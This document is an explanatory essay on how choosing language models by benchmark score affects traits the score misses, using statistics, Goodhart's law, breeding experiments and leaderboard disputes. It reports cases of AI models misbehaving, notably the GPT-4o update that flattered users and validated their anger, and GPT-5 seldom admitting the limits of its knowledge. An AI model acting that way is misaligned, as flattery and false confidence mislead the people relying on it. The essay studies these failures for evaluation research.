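# Choosing AI models by benchmark score: what happens to the traits the score does not measure

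## How models are chosen by score

Developers of large language models usually train many versions, test them and keep the one that scores best. Organisations that buy models often choose in a similar way, using public rankings. Choosing this way tends to deliver more of whatever the test measures. It is less obvious how it affects traits the test leaves out, such as honesty, robustness or the ability to work in a team, and whether it predictably makes them worse.

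Meta privately tested 27 model variants before it released Llama 4, according to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025). A developer with that many variants of one model might give them all the same test and release the highest scorer, without checking how often each one presents a guess as fact instead of answering "I don't know". The variants probably differ in this, so the released one may do it more or less often than the rest. Employers who hire by test score face a similar problem, which psychologists have studied for a century.

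The test is usually a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the answers. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, warns that researchers often report a benchmark result as though it were the ability itself. A high mark in mathematics may partly reflect questions that were in the model's training data, and it can drop when someone changes the names in a word problem. Bean, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what matters*, reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that only 16% used statistical tests when comparing models and roughly half tested something vaguely defined or contested. The measured score, meaning the result or rank used to choose a model, can therefore be a rough guide even to the trait it is named after.

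A leaderboard lists models in order of score. Some leaderboards rank models on fixed test sets, and others, called arenas, rank them by the votes of people who compare their answers. A checkpoint is a saved state of a model during or after training. The candidate pool is the set someone chooses from, which may contain checkpoints, variants or released models. An unmeasured trait is any property that matters but plays no part in the choice.

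### In the laboratory, at release and at the buyer's desk

Developers do most selection privately, inside the laboratory. *Don't stop me now* (2026) describes two standard procedures. A developer can train for a planned length of time and then keep the checkpoint with the best validation score, which is measured on data held out from training. Or the developer can stop training once that score no longer improves and keep the best checkpoint so far.

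*From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Chang, Zhang and Wu, 2026) examined 75 training runs on small and mid-sized models, with 10 to 31 checkpoints in each. The median gap between the best and worst checkpoint of a run was 3.5 percentage points of accuracy. In the 60 mathematics runs used to test selection methods, choosing the checkpoint with the best accuracy on about 300 held-out questions beat keeping the last checkpoint by only 0.01 points on fresh questions, with an uncertainty range from −0.33 to +0.35. Choosing by validation loss, which measures how little probability a model gives to the reference answers, led to accuracy 0.70 points lower than keeping the last checkpoint, a small example of how selecting on one measure can worsen another.

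*Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) notes that most papers on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (training on problems whose answers a program can check) do not specify their method for picking a checkpoint. In its experiments, reporting the best checkpoint instead of one at a fixed point in training raised the comparison methods' scores by 1.98 points and those of the paper's new method by 1.71.

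Some developers describe how they choose. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, describes a team using both scores and judgement. For its reasoning model, the team first trained on worked examples at several learning rates (the size of the steps in which training changes a model) and used a suite of benchmarks to find the best candidates. It then asked each candidate a set of informal "vibe-test" questions. At the end of this stage, the team kept a weighted average of two checkpoints.

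The team took two candidates for its general chat model into the last stage, reinforcement learning. One had the best average score, and the other scored slightly lower but did better on the vibe test. The team ranked the resulting checkpoints by average score. In a tie, it gave more weight to benchmarks that do not reward longer answers, to avoid favouring long-winded models. It also ran a last vibe test to find faults the benchmarks might have missed. At an earlier stage, the team had accepted lower mathematics scores in exchange for shorter answers, because its testers almost always preferred the shorter ones.

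A written rule can also protect traits other than the main score. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026) reports a rule that developers set in advance for choosing a checkpoint of a Tamil language model. To qualify, a checkpoint had to keep its translation scores within one point of an earlier checkpoint's, be no worse at tool use, and pass probes on identity and on crises. The developers would then choose the earliest qualifying checkpoint within two points of the best chat score. No checkpoint qualified, so they waived one identity item, applied the rest of the rule, and released a model that still fails that item.

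Some developers combine several checkpoints into a merged model instead of keeping a single one. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) reports that benchmark results for individual checkpoints were noisy from step to step, and that the best merge scored 2 to 4 points higher on average across 12 benchmarks for much of training. The base model that the developers took forward was a merge. Developers still choose among merges by score, but the candidates include models that training never produced directly.

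Developers also use scores when they decide whether to release a model. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company had reviewed the update before release. It ran benchmark-style evaluations and safety checks, had experienced staff talk to the model, and gave it to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares how people respond to two versions. The evaluations looked good and the users seemed to like the model, but some of the expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy in its release process, so it had to weigh a few testers' unease against good evaluation and A/B test results, and it released the update on the basis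 of those results.

Buyers make the third choice, and they have less information than the people who make the other two. For *From Values to Benchmarks*, Samson, Gornishka and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 people at the City of Amsterdam about how they select language models. Even technical staff did not know the standard benchmarks and struggled to connect a score to their own work. They also said that raw scores would incline them to pick the highest-scoring model over others that might work equally well in practice and better fit the city's other values. The researchers' first list of ten values did not include honesty. It came up only in discussion, when the city's experts said they could accept a model that fails to answer as long as it is open about its limits.

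Leaderboards influence some other buyers less. For *The Trust Paradox*, Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026) interviewed eight computer science researchers. Five had barely heard of leaderboards, and seven relied mainly on recommendations from colleagues. The interviews cannot show how common either habit is, but they suggest that some buyers hear about public rankings only from other people, if at all.

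The pools of models in these three places are very different. Checkpoints from one run share nearly all their training, whereas the models on a leaderboard come from companies that use different data and have different ideas of good behaviour. Score and honesty may therefore be linked in one pool but not in another.

### Selecting a model and training it on the score

Selecting a model by its score does not change any of the candidates, so the developer with 27 variants cannot end up with a model less honest than the least honest of the 27. Training on a score, by contrast, changes the model's weights to raise the score, and it can produce a model unlike any in the original pool.

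Suppose 20 of 100 candidate models are honest, and a test for lying passes 80% of the honest ones and 20% of the dishonest ones. The test then passes 16 honest candidates and 16 dishonest ones, so a developer who picks at random among those that passed has a 50% chance of getting an honest model, up from 20%. Suppose the developer instead trains all 100 candidates on the test until every one passes. If the training only taught the dishonest ones how to pass, the chance is back at 20% and the test is useless. But the training may also have made some of them honest, and the chance might then be higher than the 50% from filtering. The developer can't tell which of these will happen from the pass rates measured before training.

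Incentives can also change the candidate models, even if no one trains on the benchmark itself. Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, model benchmarking as a game in which a designer gives each test item a weight and a laboratory then puts its effort where each unit raises the weighted score most. The expected improvement on each item is given by *Mv*, where *v* is the list of weights and *M* is a table that records, for each pair of items, how much feasible work on one also changes the other. An item with no weight can therefore still improve or get worse, depending on whether the work done to raise the weighted score helps or harms it.

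That table shows how modifying a model changes it. The effects of selection depend on how the score and the trait are correlated among finished candidates, which can differ from the effects of modification. For example, an experiment in which training for user approval produces flattery does not show that the highest-scoring of 27 finished variants will flatter more than the others. Similarly, finding that the more accurate checkpoints of a run are also more honest does not guarantee that a model trained directly to score well on an honesty test will be honest.

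Real development mixes selection and training. The Olmo team selected a checkpoint and then trained it further, so each choice shaped the next pool of candidates. In the GPT-4o case, OpenAI thinks that changes to training, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, weakened the signal that had held sycophancy in check. Selection did not cause the fault, but it let the fault through when OpenAI decided to launch the model on good test results.

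### Four ways in which selection can do harm

The claim that selecting models by score hurts a trait the score does not measure can mean more than one thing, and a small invented pool of model variants helps to distinguish the meanings. In this example, a variant's honesty is the percentage of unanswerable questions on which it admits that it cannot answer.

| Variant | Measured score | Honesty |
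| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 70 | 52 |
| B | 69 | 58 |
| C | 68 | 60 |
| D | 62 | 44 |
| E | 61 | 40 |
| F | 60 | 46 |

The standard deviation measures how widely numbers spread around their average. It is the square root of the average squared distance from that average. The six scores average 65 and have a standard deviation of about 4.1. Variant A scores 5 points above the average, or about 1.2 standard deviations. The chosen candidate's distance above the pool average, measured in standard deviations, is called the selection intensity, written *i*. Using standard deviations allows comparisons between tests with different scales.

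Correlation describes how closely two traits go together. To calculate it, we measure each variant's score and honesty in standard deviations above or below the average, multiply the two figures, and average the products over the pool. The result lies between −1 and 1. It is positive if high scorers tend to be more honest, negative if they tend to be less honest, and near zero if the two traits have no straight-line relationship. The correlation across the whole candidate pool is called the pool correlation, *r*. Here it is 0.84, which is strongly positive, but it does not show whether one trait causes the other.

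A developer who goes by score picks A, but A's winning score may be too high. If A gets only 67 on a fresh set of questions, part of its 70 was luck, and B may be the better model even by the benchmark's own standard. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) calls this the winner's curse and warns firms that choosing by raw scores leads them to expect too much from the model they pick. The curse inflates the measured score but does not by itself make A less honest.

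Honesty rises with the score in the full pool, but the two can look opposed among the chosen variants. Suppose the developer publishes only A, B and C. Among these three, honesty rises as the score falls, with a correlation of −0.96, so a reader may conclude that gains in ability reduce honesty. This apparent trade-off results from leaving out D, E and F, since no variant's honesty has changed.

A stronger claim is that the chosen model is worse on the trait than the pool average. A developer who picked at random would get that average over many tries, so selection lowers a trait when the chosen model falls below it. That does not happen here, because A's honesty is 52 and the average is 50.

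Finally, the chosen model can be worse on an unmeasured trait than another candidate that scored almost as well. Here, the developer gains one point of score but loses six points of honesty by choosing A over B, even though choosing by score still beat picking at random. If selection pushes a trait below the pool average, the score is a bad basis for choosing. But if the chosen model is worse only than a close runner-up, the developer can keep using the score and check honesty among the variants near the top.

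The Amsterdam study contains a real example of the last two kinds of harm. Samson and colleagues tested more than 30 models in Dutch, measuring factuality with knowledge questions and honesty with 530 prompts that a model could not or should not simply answer. On average, models with higher factuality were slightly more honest. Yet GPT-5, which had the highest factuality score at 0.76, acknowledged its limits on only 14% of the honesty prompts, the lowest of any model tested. The older GPT-4o, in the same top band for factuality, did so on 43%. A city that chose the most factual model would have got one well below the average for honesty, even though a much more honest model ranked close behind it. The researchers suggest that recent training may reward confident answers. If so, training made GPT-5 less honest, and selection by factuality would only have put it at the top of the buyer's list.

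## What selecting on one trait does to another

A developer who picks the highest-scoring of 27 variants also gets whatever level of honesty that variant has. The effect on honesty depends on how far the winner scores above the rest and how closely honesty follows the score across the pool. If honesty and the score are linearly related, the expected effect is the pool correlation multiplied by the selection intensity, *r* × *i*.

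If the relation between score and honesty is linear, average honesty rises or falls along a straight line as the score goes up. The slope of that line equals the pool correlation *r* when both traits are measured in standard deviations above or below the pool average. In these units, a variant with score *s* has honesty *t* = *bs* + *e*, where *b* is the slope and *e* is the difference between the variant's honesty and what its score predicts. Multiplying both sides by *s* and averaging over the pool gives *r* on the left, since the correlation is the average of *s* × *t*. On the right, the average of *s*² is 1 because *s* is in standard deviations, and the average of *s* × *e* is 0 because *e* averages zero at every score, which leaves *b* = *r*.

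The chosen variants have an average score of *i*. The developer chose them by score alone, so *e* still averages zero among them, and their average honesty is *r* × *i*. The formula doesn't need a separate term for luck in the benchmark, because *r* is the correlation between honesty and the measured score, and noise in that score already lowers *r*.

If scores are normally distributed, the best of 10 variants is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 27 about 2.0, and the best of 100 2.51. Selection intensity therefore grows much more slowly than the number of variants tested. The table gives the results for 27 variants, assuming honesty is also normally distributed.

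| Pool correlation | Expected honesty of the chosen variant | Chance that it is below average | Chance that it is at least 1 standard deviation below |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| +0.3 | +0.6 | 27% | 5% |
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 16% |
| −0.3 | −0.6 | 73% | 34% |

If a trait is linearly related to the benchmark score, selecting on the score lowers the trait's expected level only if the two are negatively correlated across the pool of candidate models. If the correlation is zero, the developer gets on average what a random pick would give, although any single release may be much better or worse than that.

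How much a loss of 0.6 standard deviations in honesty matters depends on how much honesty varies in the pool. If the standard deviation among the variants is 5 percentage points, the loss is 3 points. If the pool is checkpoints of one run with a standard deviation of only 0.5 points, the loss is 0.3 points, which few users would notice.

The formula gives the average result over many such choices, and a single result can be far from it. In the invented pool of six variants, *r* was 0.84 and variant A scored 1.2 standard deviations above the mean, so the formula predicts that its honesty would be about 57.5, but it was 52.

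Misses of this size are common because the trait still varies a good deal among variants with the same score. Its standard deviation among them is √(1 − *r*²) times that of the whole pool. A correlation of 0.3 leaves 95% of the original spread, and even a correlation of 0.8 leaves 60%. If five variants tie for the top score in a pool where *r* is 0.3, the most honest will on average be about 1.1 standard deviations more honest than the average of the five. That is more than the developer would gain or lose in honesty by selecting on the score. The Amsterdam study found a gap of this kind between GPT-5 and GPT-4o, which differed in honesty despite similar factuality.

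### Why the top scorer is rarely the best on a related trait

Even when a trait rises with the score, the highest scorer usually isn't the candidate with the most of that trait. *Why the tails come apart* (Lewis, 2014) gives examples from sport. Tall men are better at basketball, yet many thousands of American men who don't play professionally are taller than the average professional player. The players with the fastest tennis serves on record were not the best players of their time.

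Lewis explains this with an imaginary world in which wealth depends equally on intelligence and conscientiousness, and the two are unrelated. Suppose ten people are 4 standard deviations above average in intelligence. They are probably ordinary in conscientiousness, and it would be surprising if even one of them were 2 standard deviations above average in it. But around 500 people will be at 3 standard deviations in intelligence, and about 11 of them should be at least 2 above average in conscientiousness. Those 11 are richer than a typical member of the most intelligent ten. The richest person therefore tends to come from the larger group just below the top in intelligence.

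On a graph of two correlated traits, the points form a rough ellipse. Its ends are rounded, so the point furthest to the right is usually not the highest. In a pool of 27 variants where benchmark score and honesty have a correlation of 0.3, the top scorer is also the most honest about one time in ten. If the two traits were independent, it would be one time in 27.

When the correlation is positive, the top scorer is still a good choice because it has the highest expected honesty of any candidate. Lewis draws the same conclusion about charities. The one with the best estimate is probably not the best charity, but it is still the best bet. He also considers whether too much of a useful trait does harm, as when very tall players lose agility. He thinks such hidden trade-offs are common, but even without them, the top scorer on one trait tends not to be the top scorer on another.

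### Goodhart's law and its four kinds

People often use Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, to explain the harm done by choosing on scores. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the law its best-known wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) expands an earlier discussion by Garrabrant and distinguishes four ways this can happen.

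In regressional Goodhart, the measure equals the goal plus random noise. Selecting for a high measure also selects for noise, so the goal comes out lower than the measure suggests. The formula *r* × *i* covers this case completely. Because the correlation is positive but less than 1, the goal still improves, but by less than the score does. This shortfall is unavoidable with any inexact measure, and Manheim and Garrabrant call regressional Goodhart the most fundamental of the four types. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that it does not seem to be what the original law was about. That seems fair, since Goodhart wrote of a statistical regularity that collapses under pressure, and here each extra point of score still brings as much of the goal as it did before.

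Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection reaches values where the relation between the two traits no longer holds. The relation may have been an approximation that worked only for ordinary values, or a different process may take over at the extremes. For example, a wind gauge may read too low once the wind exceeds the speed it was built for. The formula fails here because it uses one straight line for the whole pool.

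Causal Goodhart occurs only when someone intervenes rather than just chooses. A teacher who alters pupils' test marks raises the measure without teaching them anything. A teacher who trains pupils in general test-taking may raise their scores on two tests while making each score a worse predictor of the other. Training a model on a benchmark is also an intervention, so the formula does not cover it.

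In adversarial Goodhart, other people respond to the measure to serve their own goals. The standard example is a bounty on cobras in colonial India, which supposedly led people to breed them. A laboratory does something similar when it adjusts its models to suit a buyer's favourite leaderboard. The formula still works for the resulting pool of models, but a correlation the buyer measured before the laboratory adjusted its models may no longer hold.

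### Large errors and bent relations

The formula for regressional Goodhart is reassuring partly because extreme errors are rare in normal distributions. Some other distributions have heavy tails, meaning that the chance of a value above *x* shrinks more slowly than any exponential as *x* grows. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves how heavy tails affect selection when the measured score is the sum of true quality and an error unrelated to quality, and only candidates scoring above a threshold are kept.

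If the errors have light enough tails and quality has no upper limit, the average quality of the candidates that pass grows without limit as the threshold rises. With normal distributions, for example, a very high score most likely comes from a fairly large error combined with fairly high quality. If the errors have heavy tails and quality has sufficiently lighter ones, average quality eventually falls back to the average of the whole pool. This happens because a very high score then most likely comes from one enormous error and ordinary quality, so stricter selection picks candidates with ever larger errors.

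Suppose one of the 27 variants scores 15 points above the others because it trained on the benchmark's questions. If the leak had nothing to do with honesty, the winner's expected honesty is the pool average, even if score and honesty are correlated among the other 26.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study how the correlation between the measure and the goal among top scorers changes as selection gets stricter. With normal errors, it falls towards zero, but extremely slowly. If the errors follow a power law (a common kind of heavy tail) with a thicker tail than the goal's, it can become negative. For such cases, they derive a rough lower limit of √(1/*r*² − 1) on the fraction that can safely be chosen, where *r* is the overall correlation between measure and goal. At a correlation of 0.9, this means keeping about the top half, and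 at 0.99, the top 14%. Choosing the top 1% safely would take a correlation of 0.99995.

If the errors are independent of the goal, the top scorers average at least as much of the goal as the whole pool, even when there is a negative correlation among them. This is because a candidate with more of the goal is always at least as likely to pass the threshold. However, the top 1% can have less of the goal than the top 14%, so a developer can lose by being too selective.

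Selecting by score can do worse than picking at random when the size of the score's error depends on the goal. In an example by El-Mhamdi and Hoang, the error averages zero at every level of the goal but has its thickest tail where the goal is lowest, so stricter selection makes the expected goal fall without limit. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) gives another example, in which the goal cannot fall below zero and the error tends to be large when the goal is small. As the selection threshold rises, the average goal among the selected candidates falls towards zero, the worst possible value.

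The same paper also covers the case where the goal and the error are normally distributed and may depend on each other. Let *a* be the variance of the goal (its standard deviation squared), *b* the variance of the error, and *c* their covariance, which is positive if they tend to rise together and negative if they tend to move in opposite directions. Under strict selection, the expected goal is close to (*a* + *c*)/(*a* + *b* + 2*c*) times the threshold. This fraction is the slope of the straight line from the derivation above, in the original units instead of standard deviations. If the goal varies more than the error, the slope is positive, and the expected goal keeps rising with the threshold even though the correlation between goal and measure among the selected candidates approaches zero, a case Majka and El-Mhamdi call benign.

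There is little evidence on whether real scores have heavy-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues examined how two reward models, which are trained to rate answers as people would, rated 30,000 random sequences of text fragments and 16,000 sequences written by a language model. Most of the distributions of ratings looked roughly normal, and one was ambiguous. Light-tailed ratings suggest light-tailed errors but don't prove them, and the researchers accept that errors in practice are probably not independent of quality. All these theorems also describe selection that gets stricter without end. Picking the best of 27 on a test that stops at 100% is far from that limit, so for a developer the more realistic danger is a single freak score, such as the one from the leaked test.

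If the relation between score and honesty is curved, selecting for a high score can lower honesty even without outlying scores. Suppose that average honesty at a score of *s* is 0.3*s* − 0.2(*s*² − 1), with both in standard deviations from the mean. Honesty then rises with the score until about 0.75 standard deviations above the mean and falls after that. The correlation across the whole pool is still +0.3, but variants that score more than 2 standard deviations above the mean are, on average, less honest than the pool as a whole.

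| Choice | Expected honesty from *r* × *i* | Expected honesty with the bend |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best of 10 | +0.46 | +0.12 |
| Best of 27 | +0.60 | −0.05 |
| Best of 100 | +0.75 | −0.34 |

If honesty rises with benchmark score across most of the pool but falls among the top scorers, a developer could measure a positive correlation and would still get a less honest model each time they tested more variants. So the rule that selection lowers a trait only when the trait correlates negatively with the score depends on the relationship being a straight line. To detect a bend, a developer can compare the average honesty of the high scorers with the average of the whole pool.

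### Choosing single hens and choosing whole cages

Animal breeders have long known that selecting for one trait can change another, which they call a correlated response. *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare* (Ellen, Rodenburg and colleagues, 2014) gives the usual equation for the change per generation: selection intensity × accuracy × genetic standard deviation. Accuracy is the correlation between what the breeder measures and an animal's breeding value, the part of a trait that it passes on. For a trait the breeder did not measure, the relevant correlation is between the measured trait and the breeding value for the unmeasured one. In standard deviations, the change is again *r* × *i*, except that only the heritable part reaches the next generation. A company that releases a model copies all of it, so the whole difference carries over.

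A well-known example involves laying hens, which may peck and sometimes kill their cage mates. *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages* describes an experiment, begun in 1982, in which William Muir caged hens with the same father together and kept or rejected the whole family according to how the cage performed. Between the second and sixth generations, annual mortality in these cages fell from 68% to 8.8%. Average survival rose from 169 days to 348, and the number of eggs per hen housed rose from 91 to 237. By the sixth generation, mortality in the shared cages was about the same as among unselected hens living alone, which was 9.1%.

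Muir, Cheng and Croney (2014), in *Methods to address poultry robustness and welfare issues through breeding*, describe a comparison of this group-selected line with two others. One was an unselected control from the same original stock. The other was a sample of the commercial line that stock came from, taken 20 years later, after the company had continued to breed its hens for their output in single-bird cages. The researchers left the hens' beaks untrimmed and housed some of each line in single cages and some in cages of 12.

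The commercial hens laid the most eggs in single cages, followed by the group-selected line and then the control, but the group-selected line laid the most in cages of 12. By 58 weeks of age, 89% of the commercial hens in the shared cages had died, compared with 54% of the control hens and 20% of the group-selected hens.

The hens' behaviour fits these figures. Craig and Muir (1996), in a companion paper also called *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, observed the same three lines in 48 shared cages per line. The group-selected hens had the fewest aggressive encounters and the commercial hens the most. In contests between pairs of birds, however, group-selected and control hens did equally well, and group-selected males were more aggressive than control males. Aggression in a crowded cage may therefore be a different trait from aggression towards a single opponent.

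The rise in mortality from 54% to 89% bears most directly on unmeasured traits, because each hen was scored alone and survival among cage mates did not affect her score. The low mortality of the group-selected line is a different kind of result, since Muir selected that line for survival as well as eggs. A company had bred the commercial line for 20 years, and other changes in that time may have contributed to the deaths. The line was not a parallel arm of the experiment, although later accounts sometimes describe it as one. The conditions were also harsher than on most farms, which trim beaks and dim the lights to limit pecking.

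Ellen and colleagues explain how selecting the best individual hens can make a flock worse at the selected trait. A hen's genes have a direct effect on her own record and a social effect on the record of each cage mate. In a cage of *n* birds, her total effect on the flock is her direct effect plus *n* − 1 times her social effect. When a breeder chooses the best individuals from cages of unrelated birds, the response to selection has the same sign as the variance of the direct effects plus *n* − 1 times the covariance between direct and social effects. The covariance is negative if birds that do well tend to do so at their neighbours' expense. In a large enough cage, the covariance term can then outweigh the variance, and the flock gets worse.

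*Multilevel Selection with Kin and Non-Kin Groups* (Muir, Bijma and Schinckel, 2013) describes a later experiment on Japanese quail. The researchers ran two arms at the same time, selecting for body weight at 43 days with the same method and intensity and keeping 16 birds to a cage. The arms differed only in that one housed birds in families of half-siblings and the other mixed birds from different families. The researchers estimated the direct variance at 24.6 and the covariance at −1.2. Adding the covariance once for each of a bird's 15 cage mates gives 24.6 − 18 = 6.6, so selection in mixed cages should have achieved very little.

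That is roughly what happened. Weight rose by 0.13 grams per round of selection in the mixed cages and by 1.30 grams in the family cages, where a bird that harmed its neighbours also harmed its own relatives' records. Mortality was 8.5% in the mixed cages and 6.6% in the family cages. This experiment was much better controlled than the comparison of hens, but the difference in deaths was much smaller. The weight measure also partly reflected survival, because the researchers counted birds that died as weighing zero.

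Selection for survival in commercial conditions has had less consistent results. Ellen and colleagues report a programme that chose individually housed hens by how long their relatives lived in shared cages. Compared with an unselected control, the selected line survived 13 days longer in the first generation, 12 days less in the fifth and 19 days longer in the sixth. The researchers note that deaths from cannibalism are very sensitive to crowding, light and climate.

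The sign of the correlation also varies across species with no consistent pattern, and it can differ between populations of one species. Mink that bite more also receive more bites, whereas crossbred hens that live longer tend to shorten the lives of others. Ellen and colleagues predict that selecting the longest-lived hens, with a selection intensity of 1 and unrelated cage mates, would increase average survival by 9.7 days in purebred hens but reduce it by 8.1 days in crossbred hens.

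## How much of a top rank is luck

When a developer tests 27 variants and keeps the highest scorer, that variant probably ranked first partly by luck. A variant's score is its true level, the percentage it would get right on an endless supply of similar questions, plus an error that depends on which questions the benchmark happened to include. These errors average out to about zero across all the variants, but a variant whose error raises its score is more likely to finish first. The top score therefore tends to overstate the winner's true level, an effect called the winner's curse. Scores at the bottom tend to be too low for the same reason.

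*SOTA or Luck?* simulates two models on 500 tasks, with true solve rates of 50% and 50.5%. Over 3,000 simulated tests, the winning score averaged 51.5%, but the winner's true rate averaged only 50.3%. The worse model won 43% of the time. A developer who always chose the winner would still lose only about 0.2 points of true ability compared with always having the better model. When models are nearly tied, luck inflates the winner's score much more than it lowers the true ability of the model chosen. When the gap was 10 points, the better model nearly always won, and the winning score was inflated by less than 0.01 points.

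The paper defines the bias at rank *k*, on a benchmark of *N* tasks, as the expected gap between the score of whichever model lands there and that model's true level:

*b*(*k*) = E[score of the model at rank *k* − its true level]

Among models with the same true level, luck inflates the top score by about δ/√*N*, where *N* is the number of tasks in the benchmark. δ is the largest error to expect among the tied models if each error varied as much as a result on a single task, and it grows with the number of tied models. Halving the inflation takes about four times as many tasks.

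Suppose all 27 variants have a true accuracy of 50% on a 500-question test. Each score then has a standard error (the typical size of its chance error) of about 2.2 points. If the variants' errors were independent, the highest of the 27 scores would be about 2.0 standard errors above the average, or about 54.5%. The developer would see a gain of about 4.5 points even though the variants are equally good.

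On a real leaderboard nobody knows the models' true levels, so the researchers estimate the inflation by resampling. For a benchmark of 500 tasks, they draw 268 at random, allowing repeats, and rank all the models on that draw. They then measure how far the winner's score on the draw exceeds the same model's score on the full benchmark. They average this excess over 5,000 draws, scale it down because a smaller test is noisier, and subtract the result from the published top score. They draw fewer than 500 tasks because some of the gaps between published scores are themselves luck. If they drew the full 500, they would treat too much of those gaps as real and underestimate the inflation.

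To test the correction, the researchers ranked models on half of each benchmark's tasks and scored them again on the other half. The winner's score was off by an average of 2.4 points before the correction and 0.7 after it. The method can overcorrect when the leader is far ahead. In the simulation with a 10-point gap, it subtracted about 0.18 points although the true inflation was under 0.01.

### Corrected scores and leading tiers

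The researchers applied the method to 14 benchmarks. The corrections to the top score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points and exceeded one point on seven benchmarks. The researchers also sorted models into tiers, using the range that covers the middle 80% of each model's ranks across the draws. The leading tier starts with the top model and adds the next ones down for as long as all their ranges share at least one rank. On 12 of the 14 benchmarks, the leading tier contained more than one model.

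| Benchmark | Tasks | Models | Top score | Corrected | Models in leading tier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WildBench | 988 | 63 | 79.8 | 79.7 | 2 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 173 | 79.2 | 78.3 | 13 |
| Tau2 Telecom | 114 | 7 | 98.3 | 98.1 | 1 |
| Tau2 Airline | 50 | 7 | 69.0 | 65.9 | 5 |
| LiveBench instruction following | 50 | 81 | 86.8 | 82.9 | 19 |

SWE-bench Verified tests whether AI systems can fix real software bugs. In the February 2026 snapshot the researchers used, two entries tied for first place. Each came first in about 30% of the draws, and the third-place entry came first in 26%. An entry consists of a model and the software that runs it as an agent. Three of the top seven entries used the same model, Claude 4.5 Opus, so part of the competition at the top was between different software running that model.

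The record on this benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, by a median of 0.8 points. Seven of those rises were smaller than the estimated inflation in the 2026 leaders' scores, which is 0.9 points. A rise that small is weak evidence that the new leader is better than the old one, although many small rises can add up to real progress.

The estimated inflation is more certain than the size of the leading tier. When the researchers allowed for the possibility that tasks from the same software project are easy or hard together, the estimated inflation hardly changed, but the tier shrank from 13 models to 4. When they widened the ranges to cover 99% of each model's ranks, the tier grew to 29.

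*The Leaderboard Lottery*, a paper at the 2026 ICML conference, reports simulations based on data from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models whose weights anyone can download. The reported winner was truly the best model between 0% and 58% of the time, depending on the task. The paper proposes publishing a confidence set instead of a single winner. The set keeps every model that the data cannot rule out as the best, and it is designed to include the true best at least 95% of the time. On these tasks, the sets contained 8 to 35 models, so a buyer would have many models to choose from on other grounds.

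The choice of subjects also makes a model's rank uncertain. Neuhof and Benjamini found in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* that rankings on MMLU, a test covering many academic subjects, vary substantially by subject. A different mix of subjects could therefore produce a different winner, even if each subject had enough questions to nearly eliminate luck within it.

### The dispute over private testing

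Meta tested the 27 Llama 4 variants on Chatbot Arena, which turns visitors' votes into scores with a Bradley–Terry model, a method that estimates each AI model's strength from its wins and losses and the strength of its opponents. *The Leaderboard Illusion* tracked private testing there from January to March 2025 and found 10 private models from Google and none from academic laboratories. It also found another 16 from Meta on the site's image leaderboard. Several of the paper's authors work at Cohere, a company with models on Chatbot Arena.

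"The Leaderboard Illusion" objects that a developer can test many variants on Chatbot Arena and publish only the best score. To measure the benefit, the researchers submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a Cohere model. They scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

Arena, the organisation that runs the leaderboard, correctly replied that the difference between the identical copies was ordinary noise, since their margins of error overlapped. The margins were about 20 points either way, and if they are 95% intervals, two identical models would differ by about 12 points on average. But a developer who can publish the higher of two such scores gains about 6 points from this noise on average.

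The two sides also disagree about how much a developer gains from testing many variants. The paper's simulation originally showed a gain of about 100 points, and a revised version shows about 50 points for 20 variants. Arena's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, objects that the original result depended entirely on the assumed spread in the variants' scores. When Arena simulated identical variants, the gain was about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and Arena said even this would fade as new votes came in.

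Arena's estimate covers only luck, since its simulated variants were identical, while the paper's also includes the benefit of finding a variant that voters actually prefer. Arena considers finding such a variant a proper use of a leaderboard. For unmeasured traits, real differences between variants matter more than luck. If the variants that voters prefer also tend to be less honest, new votes will correct an inflated score, but the developer will still have released a less honest model.

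The Llama 4 model on the leaderboard was also not the standard release. The developer Simon Willison (2025) quotes Arena's statement that Meta had entered "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and should have made this clearer. Arena then added the openly available version. Willison also criticised Arena's first reply to the paper for ignoring the main problem. He thinks that letting companies withhold their other scores encourages them to game the ranking and hides useful evidence about how good their models are.

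Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), still lets developers test several variants, and Arena shares those results only with them. Arena marks the released model's score as preliminary until the model has received enough votes after release. Those votes cannot have influenced the developer's choice of variant, so a score based on them alone is free of the winner's curse.

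Even with many votes, a lead can depend on very few of them. Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, found that removing 0.003% of the votes can change the top model on Chatbot Arena. They searched for the most influential votes, so this is a worst case, not the expected effect of removing a few votes at random.

### When the hidden variants are alike

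Variants of one model tend to get the same questions right and wrong, which limits what a developer can gain by testing many of them. If two variants always made the same errors, testing the second would add nothing. In the example of 27 equal variants, whose errors were independent, the winner's score was inflated by 4.5 points. If each pair's errors have a correlation of ρ, that inflation is multiplied by √(1 − ρ), so it would be 3.3 points at a correlation of 0.46 and 1.3 points at 0.92.

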